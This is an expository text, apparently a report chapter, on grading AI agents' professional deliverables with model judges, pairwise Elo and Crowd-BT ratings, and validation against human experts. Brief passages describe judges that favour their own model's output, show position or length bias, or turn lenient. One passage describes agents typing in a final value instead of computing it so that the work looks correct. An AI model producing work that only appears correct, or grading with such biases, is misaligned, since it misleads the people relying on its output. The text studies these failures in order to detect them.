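An evaluator can give the judge all the criteria at once or ask about each separately. Asking separately prevents one verdict from influencing another, but the judge has to reread the deliverable for each criterion. With a 10,000-token memo and a rubric of 55 criteria, the judge processes 550,000 tokens instead of little more than 10,000, although reusing the stored text can make this cheaper. For Harvey's tasks, Artificial Analysis puts several criteria in one prompt and instructs the judge to decide each on its own merits.

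Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five designs at the research organisation RAND:

- **Single rubric:** one prompt contains the instructions, the whole scoring scale and the response.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more structured.
- **List of items:** the judge marks each required element separately, and the program adds up the marks.
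- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software repeatedly changes the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

They tried these on school essays, biology answers, records of agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests, all of which people had already graded. The single rubric was the most accurate overall. Metaprompting and prompt optimisation often added noise or fitted the artificial examples too closely, and criteria decomposition consistently did worse than simpler designs. The list of items was not consistently better, though it may help with small models or long lists.

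The study's best-known result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, where error is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. The baselines used the same single-rubric prompts with weaker models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and two versions of Prometheus, an open model trained for grading. The reduction therefore mostly shows the effect of using a better model. The evidence for a simple design comes from the separate comparison between the five designs.

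That comparison doesn't show that experts should stop writing separate criteria. In the decomposition design, a model split up a scale that people had written for judging the response as a whole, whereas experts choose the separate requirements in APEX-Agents and Harvey's tasks. The RAND team also tested only older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and left out reasoning models because of their cost and less repeatable answers. Dev and colleagues recommend starting with the single rubric and checking any alternative against it. For a long professional rubric, the evaluator can grade the validation sample both ways and choose the cheaper method if it agrees with the experts equally well.

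In several cases, grading with the single rubric was also as accurate as grading by people without expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The comparison was small, involving three administrative assistants who graded 47 essays and three research assistants who graded 48 biology answers.

### Rubrics written by a model

Writing criteria takes experts many hours, so evaluators have begun to automate that too. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, built an evaluation from 238 business school cases, each with a solution that an expert had written for instructors. A model turned these solutions into checklists of equally weighted criteria, producing rubrics for 615 questions, with about 14 criteria each. The rubrics still rely on expert judgement, but it came from existing teaching material.

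To test the method, three trained annotators wrote their own rubrics for some of the questions and graded the answers before seeing any automated rubric or score. They then reviewed the automated grades and found 96 per cent of them acceptable. Yet the rank correlation between their scores and the automated ones was only 0.54, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. Suppose the judge gives two answers 85 and 90 per cent, and an annotator working alone gives them 90 and 85. The annotator may find both of the judge's grades acceptable, even though the two rank the answers in opposite orders. Annotators can also accept a grade more easily when they see it before choosing their own, because people tend to adjust their opinion towards a number they have just seen.

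The scores in this evaluation are also close together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.4 per cent with partial credit and met every criterion on 49.6 per cent of questions. The automated score can't rank answers that all have full marks, while an annotator may still see differences between them. Separate rubrics lower the correlation further, since two competent people may disagree about what an answer should include.

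*EnterpriseBench* (2026) found a higher correlation when three people and a model judge used the same rubric to score 500 records of agents working on consulting cases. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the average of the people's scores was 0.736. The shared rubric probably explains only part of the difference, because the tasks and scales also differ and averaging three people's scores makes them more stable. Still, the result suggests that a low correlation can come from disagreement about what to grade, as well as from a judge that applies the criteria badly.

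The 96 per cent gives an evaluator some reason to trust an average over hundreds of questions, where errors in both directions can cancel out, but the 0.54 is a reason not to use the scores to choose between two similar answers. Neither figure measures whether the instructor's solution covers everything that matters. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their judge doesn't look for false or unsupported statements outside the checklist, which the search for hallucinations in Harvey's tasks does.

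### Judges that open files and run code

Most of the judges described so far read text that other software has extracted from a deliverable, which can hide faults. If an agent types the final value into a financial model instead of calculating it, the extracted text may look the same as that of a working model. A person would change the discount rate and check whether the value changes. A judge can do this too if it is an agent with its own tools.

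*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed using agents to evaluate other agents. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) is a recent example, with 70 requests from professionals about real spreadsheets and 791 criteria. The files contain 2.18 million filled cells, or about 31,000 per request, which is a lot to put in a prompt. The judge is an agent that can open the file. Some criteria require a list to be complete, and others require it to contain nothing extra. If the request were for all overdue invoices, a correct answer would list every one and leave out any that a customer had already paid. The best of 20 model configurations used Gemini 4 Argon and passed 38.3 per cent of its attempts.

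A judge that can open the file can still be wrong about it. The Center for AI Safety's judge for the Remote Labor Index could open files, but it was far more lenient than human graders. A spreadsheet should be easier to inspect than a 3D model, because the judge can read its cells and formulas with code, but the evaluator still has to compare the judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts.

A judge that is an agent can fail in the same ways as the agents it grades. It might run out of time, open the wrong sheet or change the file before checking it. The evaluator should therefore give it a fresh copy of each deliverable, save its transcript, and treat a crash as a missing grade instead of a failed criterion. If the transcripts show that the judge writes nearly the same code for a criterion every time, an expert can check that code once and add it to the harness, which saves the cost of using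 a model for that criterion.

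## Ranking systems by having models compare their work

Two deliverables can meet every criterion in a rubric and still differ in ways a client would notice. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces a GDPval task in which an audio technician draws a one-page stage plot for a touring band, showing each venue where to put the microphones, amplifiers and monitors. An expert could write criteria for much of this, such as putting the front of the stage at the bottom of the page and the drummer's monitor at about ten o'clock. But the crew also has to read the plot quickly, which depends on the spacing, the icons and what the technician leaves out. Nobody could list every good and bad layout, but a judge who sees two plots side by side can pick the clearer one.

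Comparison therefore suits work whose quality depends on structure, style and judgement. It saves experts the hours of writing criteria, but it checks facts poorly, because a judge without criteria has to notice a wrong figure unaided. People can also find comparisons hard. For example, agreement was low between graders comparing AI deliverables for the Remote Labor Index.

### One match in GDPval-AA

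GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, ranks systems entirely by comparing their work. The company has replaced its original single judge with a panel of three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

Suppose two systems have each drawn the stage plot. The software randomly labels their files Submission A and Submission B, so the judge isn't told which system made which and neither system always comes first. It gives the judge each PDF, Word, Excel or PowerPoint file both as text and as page images, since the text of a stage plot would contain the word "Drums" but not show where the drums are. The judge also receives the brief and any files that came with it, and decides which submission responds better to the task. The professional's own stage plot isn't used in the match.

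Only one of the three judges grades each match, but each system's rating combines verdicts from all three. This costs about a third as much as having all three grade every match, and the evaluator can spend the savings on more matches. The exception is tasks with audio or video files. Artificial Analysis sends all of these to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process those formats directly, so any bias in its grading affects every result on them.

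The evaluator can't run every possible match, since fifty systems form 1,225 pairs, or 269,500 matches across the 220 tasks. So the software starts with a balanced sample, in which each system faces a variety of opponents, tasks and judges. Once it has rough ratings, it mostly pairs systems with close ratings, because the results of those matches are the hardest to predict and so the most informative.

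### Turning wins into ratings

The usual way to turn such results into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a positive number called its strength, *s*, and assumes that

P(X beats Y) = s(X) / (s(X) + s(Y)).

A system with twice its opponent's strength should therefore win two thirds of their matches. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which a system with ten times the strength of another has a rating 400 points higher. If *d* is X's rating minus Y's, the formula becomes

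P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was about 85 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, another of its tests. Astra's probability of winning a match is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−85/400)), or about 62 per cent. The company calls this gap substantial, but Sol would still win about 38 matches in 100. With a gap of 200 points, the higher-rated model would win 76 per cent of matches, and with 400 points, 91 per cent.

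To illustrate the fitting, suppose there are three systems and each pair plays 30 matches. A tie counts as half a win for each system.

| Match-up | Wins for the first | Ties | Wins for the second | Score with ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 19 | 4 | 7 | 21–9 |
| X against Z | 22 | 2 | 6 | 23–7 |
| Y against Z | 18 | 6 | 6 | 21–9 |

X has 44 wins in total, Y has 30 and Z has 16. The best-fitting strengths are those for which the formula predicts exactly these totals. A computer finds them by starting with equal strengths, raising those of systems that won more than predicted, lowering the others, and repeating until the totals match. Here the strengths are 4 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z. With these strengths, X should win 20 of its matches against Y (4/6 of them) and 24 of its matches against Z (4/5 of them), for a total of 44. The totals for Y and Z match too.

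Doubling a system's strength adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. If the evaluator sets Z's rating at 1600, Y gets 1720 and X gets 1841.

The fit predicts scores of 20, 24 and 20 for the three match-ups, and the actual scores were 21, 23 and 21. Small differences like these are normal, but large ones would mean that a single scale doesn't describe the systems well. For example, if X usually beat Y, Y usually beat Z and Z usually beat X, all by the same margin, all three would get the same rating. This could happen if each system were good at a different kind of work, so evaluators should also look at the results by occupation or file type.

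Splitting ties also loses information. Two systems that always tie get the same rating as two that each win half their matches, even though a client would have more reason to care which of the second pair did the job.

### How precise the ratings are

Claude Opus 5.5 leads GDPval-AA with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 26 points. The 9-point lead means Opus 5.5 would win about 51 per cent of its matches against Muse Wonder Full. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the lead has a margin of error of about 36 points, so the order of the top three could easily be different.

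Under the simple Bradley–Terry model, estimating a system's rating with a margin of error of 26 points requires about 700 independent matches against evenly matched opponents. GDPval's expert graders need over an hour per comparison, so that many comparisons would take them more than 700 hours.

Extra matches reduce only part of the uncertainty. GDPval-AA uses one run per task, so all of a system's matches on the stage plot task involve the same PDF. Judging that PDF 20 times instead of three gives a better estimate of how good it is, but not of how good the system's next attempt would be. To estimate that, the evaluator has to pay for more runs.

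If evaluators mostly pair systems with similar ratings, strong systems rarely meet weak ones, and the estimated gap between them depends on results against systems in between. Suppose X beats Y in 62 per cent of matches and Y beats Z in 62 per cent. The rating model predicts that X beats Z in about 73 per cent, even if the two have never met. Evaluators should hold some matches between systems with very different ratings to check such predictions.

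### Allowing for mistakes by the judges

The simple Bradley–Terry model treats every verdict as equally trustworthy. When a weak system beats a much stronger one, the upset lowers the strong system's rating, even if the judge simply misread a file. Xi Chen and colleagues addressed this in 2013 in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, which introduced the Crowd-BT model for comparisons by paid online workers of varying quality. It gives each annotator *k* a reliability, η(k), the probability that the annotator's verdict agrees with the true preference. The probability that annotator *k* prefers X to Y is then

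P(k prefers X) = η(k) × s(X)/(s(X) + s(Y)) + (1 − η(k)) × s(Y)/(s(X) + s(Y)).

The first half of the formula covers the cases where X is better in that match and the annotator gets it right, and the second half covers those where Y is better and the annotator gets it wrong. A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and 0.5 means the annotator is guessing. The original method estimates the reliabilities and the strengths together from the same comparisons.

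Suppose the judges have a reliability of 0.9 and X should win 95 per cent of the time. Under the simple model, Y should win 5 per cent of the verdicts, while under Crowd-BT the figure is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 14 per cent. A win for Y is therefore less surprising under Crowd-BT and lowers X's rating by less.

Crowd-BT also widens the gaps between ratings. If X wins 62 per cent of the verdicts, the simple model puts it 85 points ahead. If the judges' reliability is 0.9, Crowd-BT puts X's true win rate at 65 per cent and its lead at about 108 points. So on a leaderboard fitted with Crowd-BT, converting a rating gap into a win rate in the usual way overstates how often the judges will prefer the higher-rated system.

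Artificial Analysis now uses Crowd-BT for both GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, with judge reliability estimated from past verdicts. It reports that the switch changed the ratings but largely preserved the order of the systems. However, Crowd-BT can only allow for random mistakes. If all three judges prefer long documents, they may all choose the longer deliverable even when it is worse, and Crowd-BT cannot distinguish this shared bias from a real difference in quality.

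### Combining comparisons with a rubric

AA-Briefcase uses a rubric to check facts and uses comparisons to judge qualities that are hard to write down. Its 91 private tasks are set in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts from companies including Google and McKinsey built the projects around nearly 2,000 source files, with thousands of emails and Slack messages that sometimes contradict one another. The agent does each task in a separate run. Later tasks may come with standard versions of earlier work, so that an early mistake doesn't affect later results.

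Each deliverable receives three kinds of grade, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes:

- **Rubric:** a judge marks whether the deliverable follows the instructions, uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusions.
- **Analytical quality:** a judge decides which of two systems' deliverables is more thorough, rigorous and well supported.
- **Presentation:** a judge decides which of the two looks more professional.

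One judge from a panel of three gives each verdict, as in GDPval-AA. For the rubric, however, the same judge always marks a given criterion, so a judge that is too strict about a criterion is equally strict with every system.

A pass rate and an Elo rating are on different scales, so the software turns the rubric results into artificial matches. If one system met 12 of a task's 20 criteria and another met 9, the software could record a win for the first. No judge is involved in this step, so the fit doesn't need to allow for judging mistakes. The software then combines these matches with the two kinds of real comparison to produce a single rating. The 62 per cent for GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol is based on this mixture, so it isn't a forecast of how often a judge would prefer Astra's deliverable.

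The separate results are worth publishing alongside the combined one, because a system can make up for weak analysis with good design. At launch, Claude Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analytical quality, but Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the lead on presentation. The systems with the best presentation often checked how their pages looked before submitting them. Fable 5 did so about 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 about 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. Checking how a page looks helps an agent find overlapping text, but it doesn't help the agent find a wrong assumption in a forecast.

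### What a ranking cannot show

Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined rating when AA-Briefcase launched, but it met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the 91 tasks. On 31 of the tasks, no system met more than half of the criteria. Someone who saw only the ranking would know which system to choose, but not that its work would nearly always need correcting.

Any ranking based only on comparisons between AI systems measures how good their work is relative to each other's, not whether it is good enough to use. The judge picks a winner or calls a tie even if both deliverables are unusable, and an excellent deliverable may lose to another excellent one. The ratings would stay the same if every system improved by the same amount.

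The ratings also have no natural zero. Adding 500 points to every rating changes none of the predicted win rates, so the evaluator has to choose a value for one of them. For GDPval-AA v2.1, the company sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Opus 5.5, at 1866, is 266 points ahead, which the usual conversion turns into a predicted win rate of about 82 per cent in matches between the two. The ratings don't show whether a venue could set up a stage from either system's plot.

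Ratings from different scales are also easy to confuse because the scales can have different anchors. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article, Claude Opus 4.8 had a rating of about 1890 on the original GDPval-AA scale and 1638 on the version 2 scale. The lower rating doesn't mean the model got worse. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was similar on both scales, at 121 and 107 points, which correspond to expected win rates of 67 and 65 per cent.

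### Human work at 1,000 points

Artificial Analysis (2026) did claim to compare AI systems with people in version 2 of GDPval-AA. In June, it announced that it had reset the scale so that human performance was at 1000 points. Claude Fable 5 had 1818, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1638 and GPT-5.5 had 1531.

Taken literally, these ratings imply that Fable 5's deliverable, with a lead of 818 points, would beat the human one in 99 per cent of comparisons, and that even GPT-5.5's would win more than 95 per cent. By comparison, the best rate on OpenAI's own GDPval leaderboard in February was 74 per cent, which would mean a lead of only about 180 points even if all the ties counted as wins.

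Some of the difference may be real, because the June ranking includes newer systems. But model judges may also choose AI work over human work more often than experts do. And if the human deliverables were mostly compared with work from weak systems, the gap between people and the best systems would depend on a long chain of predictions instead of direct comparisons. The announcement doesn't explain how the company arrived at the human rating, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

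Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, raised this problem on 16 June. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), he objected that the source of the human rating was unclear and that AI models were judging other AI models on public questions. He had criticised the earlier version in April, when Gemini 3.1 was the only judge, and gentic.news quotes him as saying it "tells us nothing". Both sites mix his remarks with their own commentary, so his full argument may be more careful than their summaries.

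His point about the human rating is the hardest to answer, because readers will use it to compare models with professionals, so the method behind it should be published. His objection to AI judges is too sweeping if he meant it literally. Experts can grade some of the same matches, and if the AI judges usually agree with them, the ranking is informative. His objection to public questions is sound, because answers can leak, but it applies less to AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are private and whose agents have no internet access.

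Artificial Analysis has since changed much of what Mollick criticised, though its announcements don't present the changes as a reply to him. It gave private tests more weight in its overall index, to make the index harder to game, and later removed GDPval-AA from the index. It also anchored the scale to DeepSeek's model instead of human work, which removed both the doubtful human figure and the only comparison with professionals.

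An evaluator who has the reference deliverables can restore that comparison by entering the professional as another competitor. The evaluator should compare the professional's work directly with that of the strongest systems, and experts should judge some of these matches. The evaluator can then report the share of matches against the professional that each system wins or ties, which is easier to interpret than a rating. A win doesn't prove that the system's work is usable, because the professional's version might have been poor. Experts could therefore also review about 50 randomly chosen deliverables from each leading system and decide whether a client would accept them, as graders for the Remote Labor Index do.

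## Testing an automated grader against human experts

Comparing an automated grader's verdicts with experts' is fairly simple, but the results are harder to interpret because experts disagree with one another and a grader can often match their verdicts without looking at the work.

### Running a validation study

The study has four steps:

1. Draw runs at random from many tasks and several systems, including the strongest ones available.
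2. Have at least two experts from the right occupation grade each deliverable. They shouldn't know which system made it, what the automated grader decided or what the other expert decided.
3. Run the automated grader on the same deliverables, with the prompt and settings it will have in the real evaluation.
4. Calculate how often the experts agree with each other and how often the grader agrees with an expert, using the same formula for both. Then repeat the calculation for each system.

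The sample needs to include work from strong systems because a grader that recognises bad work may still pass work that is nearly good enough. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, for example, became far too lenient once the deliverables improved.

Testing a grader requires two experts per deliverable because, with only one, the evaluator can't tell who was wrong when the grader and the expert disagree. If the grader matches one expert 75 per cent of the time, the remaining 25 per cent could be the grader's mistakes, the expert's mistakes or questions on which competent people differ. A third expert can settle disputes, but the evaluator should keep the original verdicts, which are the only record of how much the experts differ. The evaluator also needs a separate set of graded runs for developing the grader's prompt, because anyone who revises the prompt until it fits the validation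 sample will overestimate the grader's accuracy.

Testing a grader on one run of each of GDPval's 220 public tasks, with two experts judging each deliverable, would take 440 comparisons, less than a quarter of the 1,980 OpenAI needed to evaluate one model. An agreement rate of about 70 per cent would have a margin of error of 6 percentage points either way. If the 220 runs were split evenly across five systems, each system would have only 44, with a margin of about 14 points. Ten runs of each of 22 tasks would usually be less informative than one run of each of the 220, because a grader that misunderstands a task is likely to misjudge most of the runs on it.

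### How OpenAI tested GDPval's grader

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval's automated grader from GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and trained it to compare deliverables as professionals do. They give few details of the training, so outsiders can't tell whether any verdicts were used for both training and testing. Such overlap would make the grader look better than it is.

To measure agreement, they turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the AI deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the expert's number and A is the automated grader's, then

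agreement = 1 − |H − A|.

The automated grader's verdict scores 1 if it matches an expert's, 0 if it is the opposite, and 0.5 if only one of the two is a tie. The team averaged these scores for each deliverable and then across deliverables. It applied the same formula to pairs of experts who had graded the same deliverable. Over three passes through the dataset, average agreement was 65.7 per cent between the automated grader and experts, and 70.8 per cent between experts.

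The gap of 5.1 points looks small partly because a grader that tossed a coin for each comparison would still score 50 per cent on average, whatever the experts said. Experts score 20.8 points above that level and the automated grader scores 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as much.

A grader could score higher than 70.8 per cent, the rate at which OpenAI found that experts agree with each other. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison has a verdict that most experts would give, and each expert independently gives it 82 per cent of the time. Two experts then agree in 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70 per cent of comparisons, close to OpenAI's figure. A grader that always gave the majority verdict would agree with an individual expert 82 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a grader that agrees with individual experts 65.7 per cent of the time gives the majority verdict in about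 74 per cent of comparisons. It is wrong in the other 26 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for an expert, so it makes nearly 50 per cent more mistakes. These numbers are only a guide, because real comparisons vary in difficulty.

Agreement also varies between the systems being graded. It is highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell apart from a professional's, and the automated grader does worse on capable models from OpenAI. Patwardhan and colleagues link this weakness to evidence that models often favour their own output. Since evaluators mostly want to grade new and capable models, the average of 65.7 per cent may overstate the agreement they would get.

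Finally, an agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's errors cancel out. Suppose experts prefer the AI deliverable in 50 of 100 comparisons. A grader that reverses 17 of the AI's wins and 17 of its losses agrees with the experts 66 per cent of the time and gives the correct win rate of 50 per cent. A grader that turns 34 losses into wins also agrees 66 per cent of the time, but gives a win rate of 84 per cent. The small gap in OpenAI's test is therefore evidence that the grader detects much of what experts notice, but not that it would give a system the same score as experts would.

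### Agreement without looking at the work

As AI systems improve, a worthless grader can do better on OpenAI's formula than the real one. Suppose a system wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with professionals, ties 14 per cent and loses the rest. A grader that always answers "the model wins" gets full credit for the wins and half credit for the ties:

0.60 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.67.

A grader that gives the same answer every time, without opening a file, would score 67 per cent agreement, slightly more than GDPval's grader achieved. A fixed answer can also score well on weak systems. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, won only 12.5 per cent of its comparisons. If another 10 per cent were ties, a grader that always chose the professional would score 82.5 per cent, with half credit for ties. High agreement on weak models is therefore partly a result of how rarely they win. Evaluators should calculate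 what a fixed-answer grader would score on their own sample and report it beside the automated grader's result.

The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each gave every verdict as often as it actually did, but assigned the verdicts to deliverables at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

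Suppose an expert and an automated grader each decide whether a client would accept 200 deliverables:

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Grader rejects | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The expert and the grader agree on 170 of the 200 deliverables, or 85 per cent. The expert accepts 15 per cent and the grader 20 per cent, so by chance they would both accept 3 per cent (0.15 × 0.20) and both reject 68 per cent (0.85 × 0.80). Chance agreement is therefore 71 per cent, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.48. A grader that rejected everything would also agree with the expert 85 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

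The table is more informative than either number. The expert had rejected half of the deliverables that the grader accepted, and the grader's acceptance rate is a third too high. Evaluators should publish the table as well as the kappa.

Kappa is also unstable when one verdict is rare. If the expert and the grader each accept five of the 200 deliverables and three of those are the same, kappa is 0.59. If four are the same, it is 0.79. The evaluator can reduce this instability by including more good work in the sample, but the kappa then applies to that sample and not to the usual mix of work.

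Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and two related statistics less suitable for GDPval because the verdicts have an order, in which a tie falls between a win and a loss. Ordinary kappa does treat a tie against a win as a complete disagreement, but versions for ordered verdicts exist. OpenAI's own formula can also be corrected for chance agreement. Two graders who choose verdicts at random, but give each verdict as often as the other does, would average at least 50 per cent agreement on that formula. The experts' corrected agreement is therefore at most (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.42.

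An automated grader can do much better with a specific rubric, because the questions are narrower. In the test of the APEX-Agents judge, the model and the experts disagreed on only 11 of 747 criteria, for a kappa of 0.96.

### The 94.4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders for the Remote Labor Index agree 94.4 per cent of the time on whether an AI deliverable is acceptable. But the best system at launch passed only 2.5 per cent of projects. Two graders who each passed 2.5 per cent of deliverables at random would agree 95.1 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), so the trained graders seem to have agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

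The 2.5 per cent is the share that passed a majority vote of three graders, and individual graders probably passed more. If each grader passed 2.5 per cent of deliverables at random, at least two of the three would pass the same deliverable only 0.18 per cent of the time, or on less than one of the 240 projects. The best system had six successes, so the graders must have been responding to something in the work.

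It is possible to estimate how much they agreed beyond chance by assuming that the 94.4 per cent refers to pass-or-fail verdicts on a system with a pass rate of 2.5 per cent. In that case, 5.6 per cent of pairs of graders disagreed. When three graders split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so about 84 of every 1,000 deliverables had a split vote, while only 25 passed. Kappa then depends on how many of those 25 were unanimous:

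| How the 25 deliverables passed | Average share passed by each grader | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by two votes to one | 3.6% | 93.0% | 0.20 |
| All unanimously | 5.3% | 90.0% | 0.44 |

Agreement was therefore better than chance, but much weaker than 94.4 per cent suggests. Even this range is uncertain, because the 94.4 per cent is reported without a formula or the number of deliverables, and it might count all three verdicts that graders could choose from. The figure also applies to the final version of the instructions, which the team had revised until agreement reached at least 85 per cent on a random subset of projects.

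Agreement was much lower on comparisons of two AI deliverables, at 56.9 per cent, but chance agreement would also be lower, at 33 per cent if wins for either side and ties were equally common. That gives a kappa of about 0.35, within the range for the pass-or-fail question. Graders picked opposite winners in 5.9 per cent of comparisons, and the remaining disagreements involved a tie. OpenAI's formula gives half credit for those, which would raise agreement to about 75 per cent. Agreement figures from different evaluations can't be compared unless they are calculated with the same formula.

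Mazeika and colleagues rechecked 50 projects and found no wrongful rejections, so they put the rate of such errors below 5.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The best system failed roughly 234 projects, and 5.8 per cent of those is about 14, so the check can't rule out that the system completed about 20 projects rather than the six it was credited with. When success is rare, the evaluator needs to recheck many more than 50 rejections to know whether the score is right.

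### A test of 21 model judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They used three existing sets of questions with known human preferences or correct answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, in which experts chose the answer they preferred. JudgeBench has 350 comparisons in areas such as mathematics and coding, where one answer is objectively better. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which people marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

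On MT-Bench, every judge's rate of exact agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa (counting a kappa of 0.50 as 50 points). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, agreed with people 84.9 per cent of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but most of it probably has another cause. By the formula for kappa, 85 per cent agreement with a third expected by chance gives 0.78. The rest of the gap may come from ties, which the judges may have handled badly. The exact agreement rate leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but an evaluator shouldn't expect kappa to be 40 points below the raw figure, and should calculate both on the same comparisons.

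The study's other results don't depend on this problem. Judges' rankings varied between sets of questions, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Its kappa was 0.47 on MT-Bench, close to the best judge's 0.51, but only 0.28 on JudgeBench, where the best judge had 0.88. An evaluator who chose a judge by its agreement on matters of taste could therefore end up with one that can't recognise a wrong calculation.

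A judge can also be consistently wrong, so repeating a test only shows whether its verdicts are stable. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it repeated the test, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1. But it chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time, even though every answer appeared in both positions.

Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum protocol before anyone relies on a model judge:

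1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic as the main measure of agreement, alongside the raw rate.
2. Show the judge each pair in both orders and measure how far its choices depend on position.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, at the setting with the least randomness and with stored responses switched off.
4. Test the judge on at least two sets of questions, one about preferences and one about correctness.
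5. If the judge's reliability is above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable. (Qwen's was 0.19, the difference between 69 and 50 per cent.)

For paid work, an evaluator can adapt the fourth step by including both tasks with a calculable answer and tasks where the result depends on layout or style. The protocol doesn't require measuring how well experts agree with one another. Without that measurement, a kappa of 0.45 could be due to a poor judge or to a question that experts themselves can't agree on.

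The judge models' scores are also weak evidence of how they would grade professional files. All the material was English text, and most of it was far shorter than a financial model or a legal memo. The team also suppressed the judges' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison even. They might do better with reasoning allowed, or worse on a spreadsheet of several thousand cells.

### When experts barely agree

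Some professional grading is so subjective that matching an individual expert is a poor target for an automated grader. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 115 questions from German university tax law exams. The reference solutions are divided into legal statements, each worth between half a point and 13 points. A model judge compares the answer with each statement and can give partial credit.

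To check the judge, three people with a background in tax law independently graded 20 of these statements. They all gave the same score to only three. Their intraclass correlation, which measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the statements, was 0.367. The judge agreed better with the people's average scores on 59 statements. Kendall's tau was 0.718, which means that the judge's scores and the average scores put about 86 per cent of pairs of statements in the same order, leaving ties aside.

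The two numbers measure different things and come from different samples, so they don't show that the judge is more reliable than the experts. A person who gives every answer one point too few lowers the intraclass correlation but doesn't change Kendall's tau. The judge was also compared with an average, which is more stable than one person's score because individual quirks partly cancel out. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate this effect, the average of three such graders would have a reliability of about 0.63, compared with 0.37 for one. Much of the judge's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with an average.

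Wind and colleagues more cautiously conclude that the judge follows the general tendency of expert opinion and is suitable for comparing models. They also found similar correlations, between 0.730 and 0.756, for the four systems they checked separately, and take this as a sign that the judge doesn't favour any of them. The correlations can't show that, because if the judge added a point to every statement from one system, the statements would stay in the same order and the system's correlation wouldn't change. The evaluator has to compare the average human and automated scores for each system to detect such a bias.

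### Whether a model can replace one of the experts

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and co-authors proposed in 2025, makes the comparison fairer by comparing the model and the human with the same verdicts. It needs at least three experts who have graded the same deliverables. The evaluator sets one expert aside and checks, for each deliverable, whether that expert or the model comes closer to the other experts' verdicts, then repeats this for every expert.

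Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have each graded the same 100 deliverables. The model's grade is closer than Anna's to Ben's and Carla's grades on 12 deliverables, Anna's is closer on 20, and the two are equally close on 68. The model does at least as well as Anna on 80 deliverables, and Anna does at least as well as the model on 88, so the model is 8 points behind Anna.

The test doesn't require the model to be as good as the expert, because the model is much cheaper. The evaluator chooses in advance how large a deficit the savings would justify. In this example, given the sample size, the model's true deficit against Anna is unlikely to be more than about 17 points, so the model beats her if the limit is 20 points but not if it is 10. The model passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the experts. Each comparison has to meet a stricter standard of proof than usual because the evaluator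 is making several.

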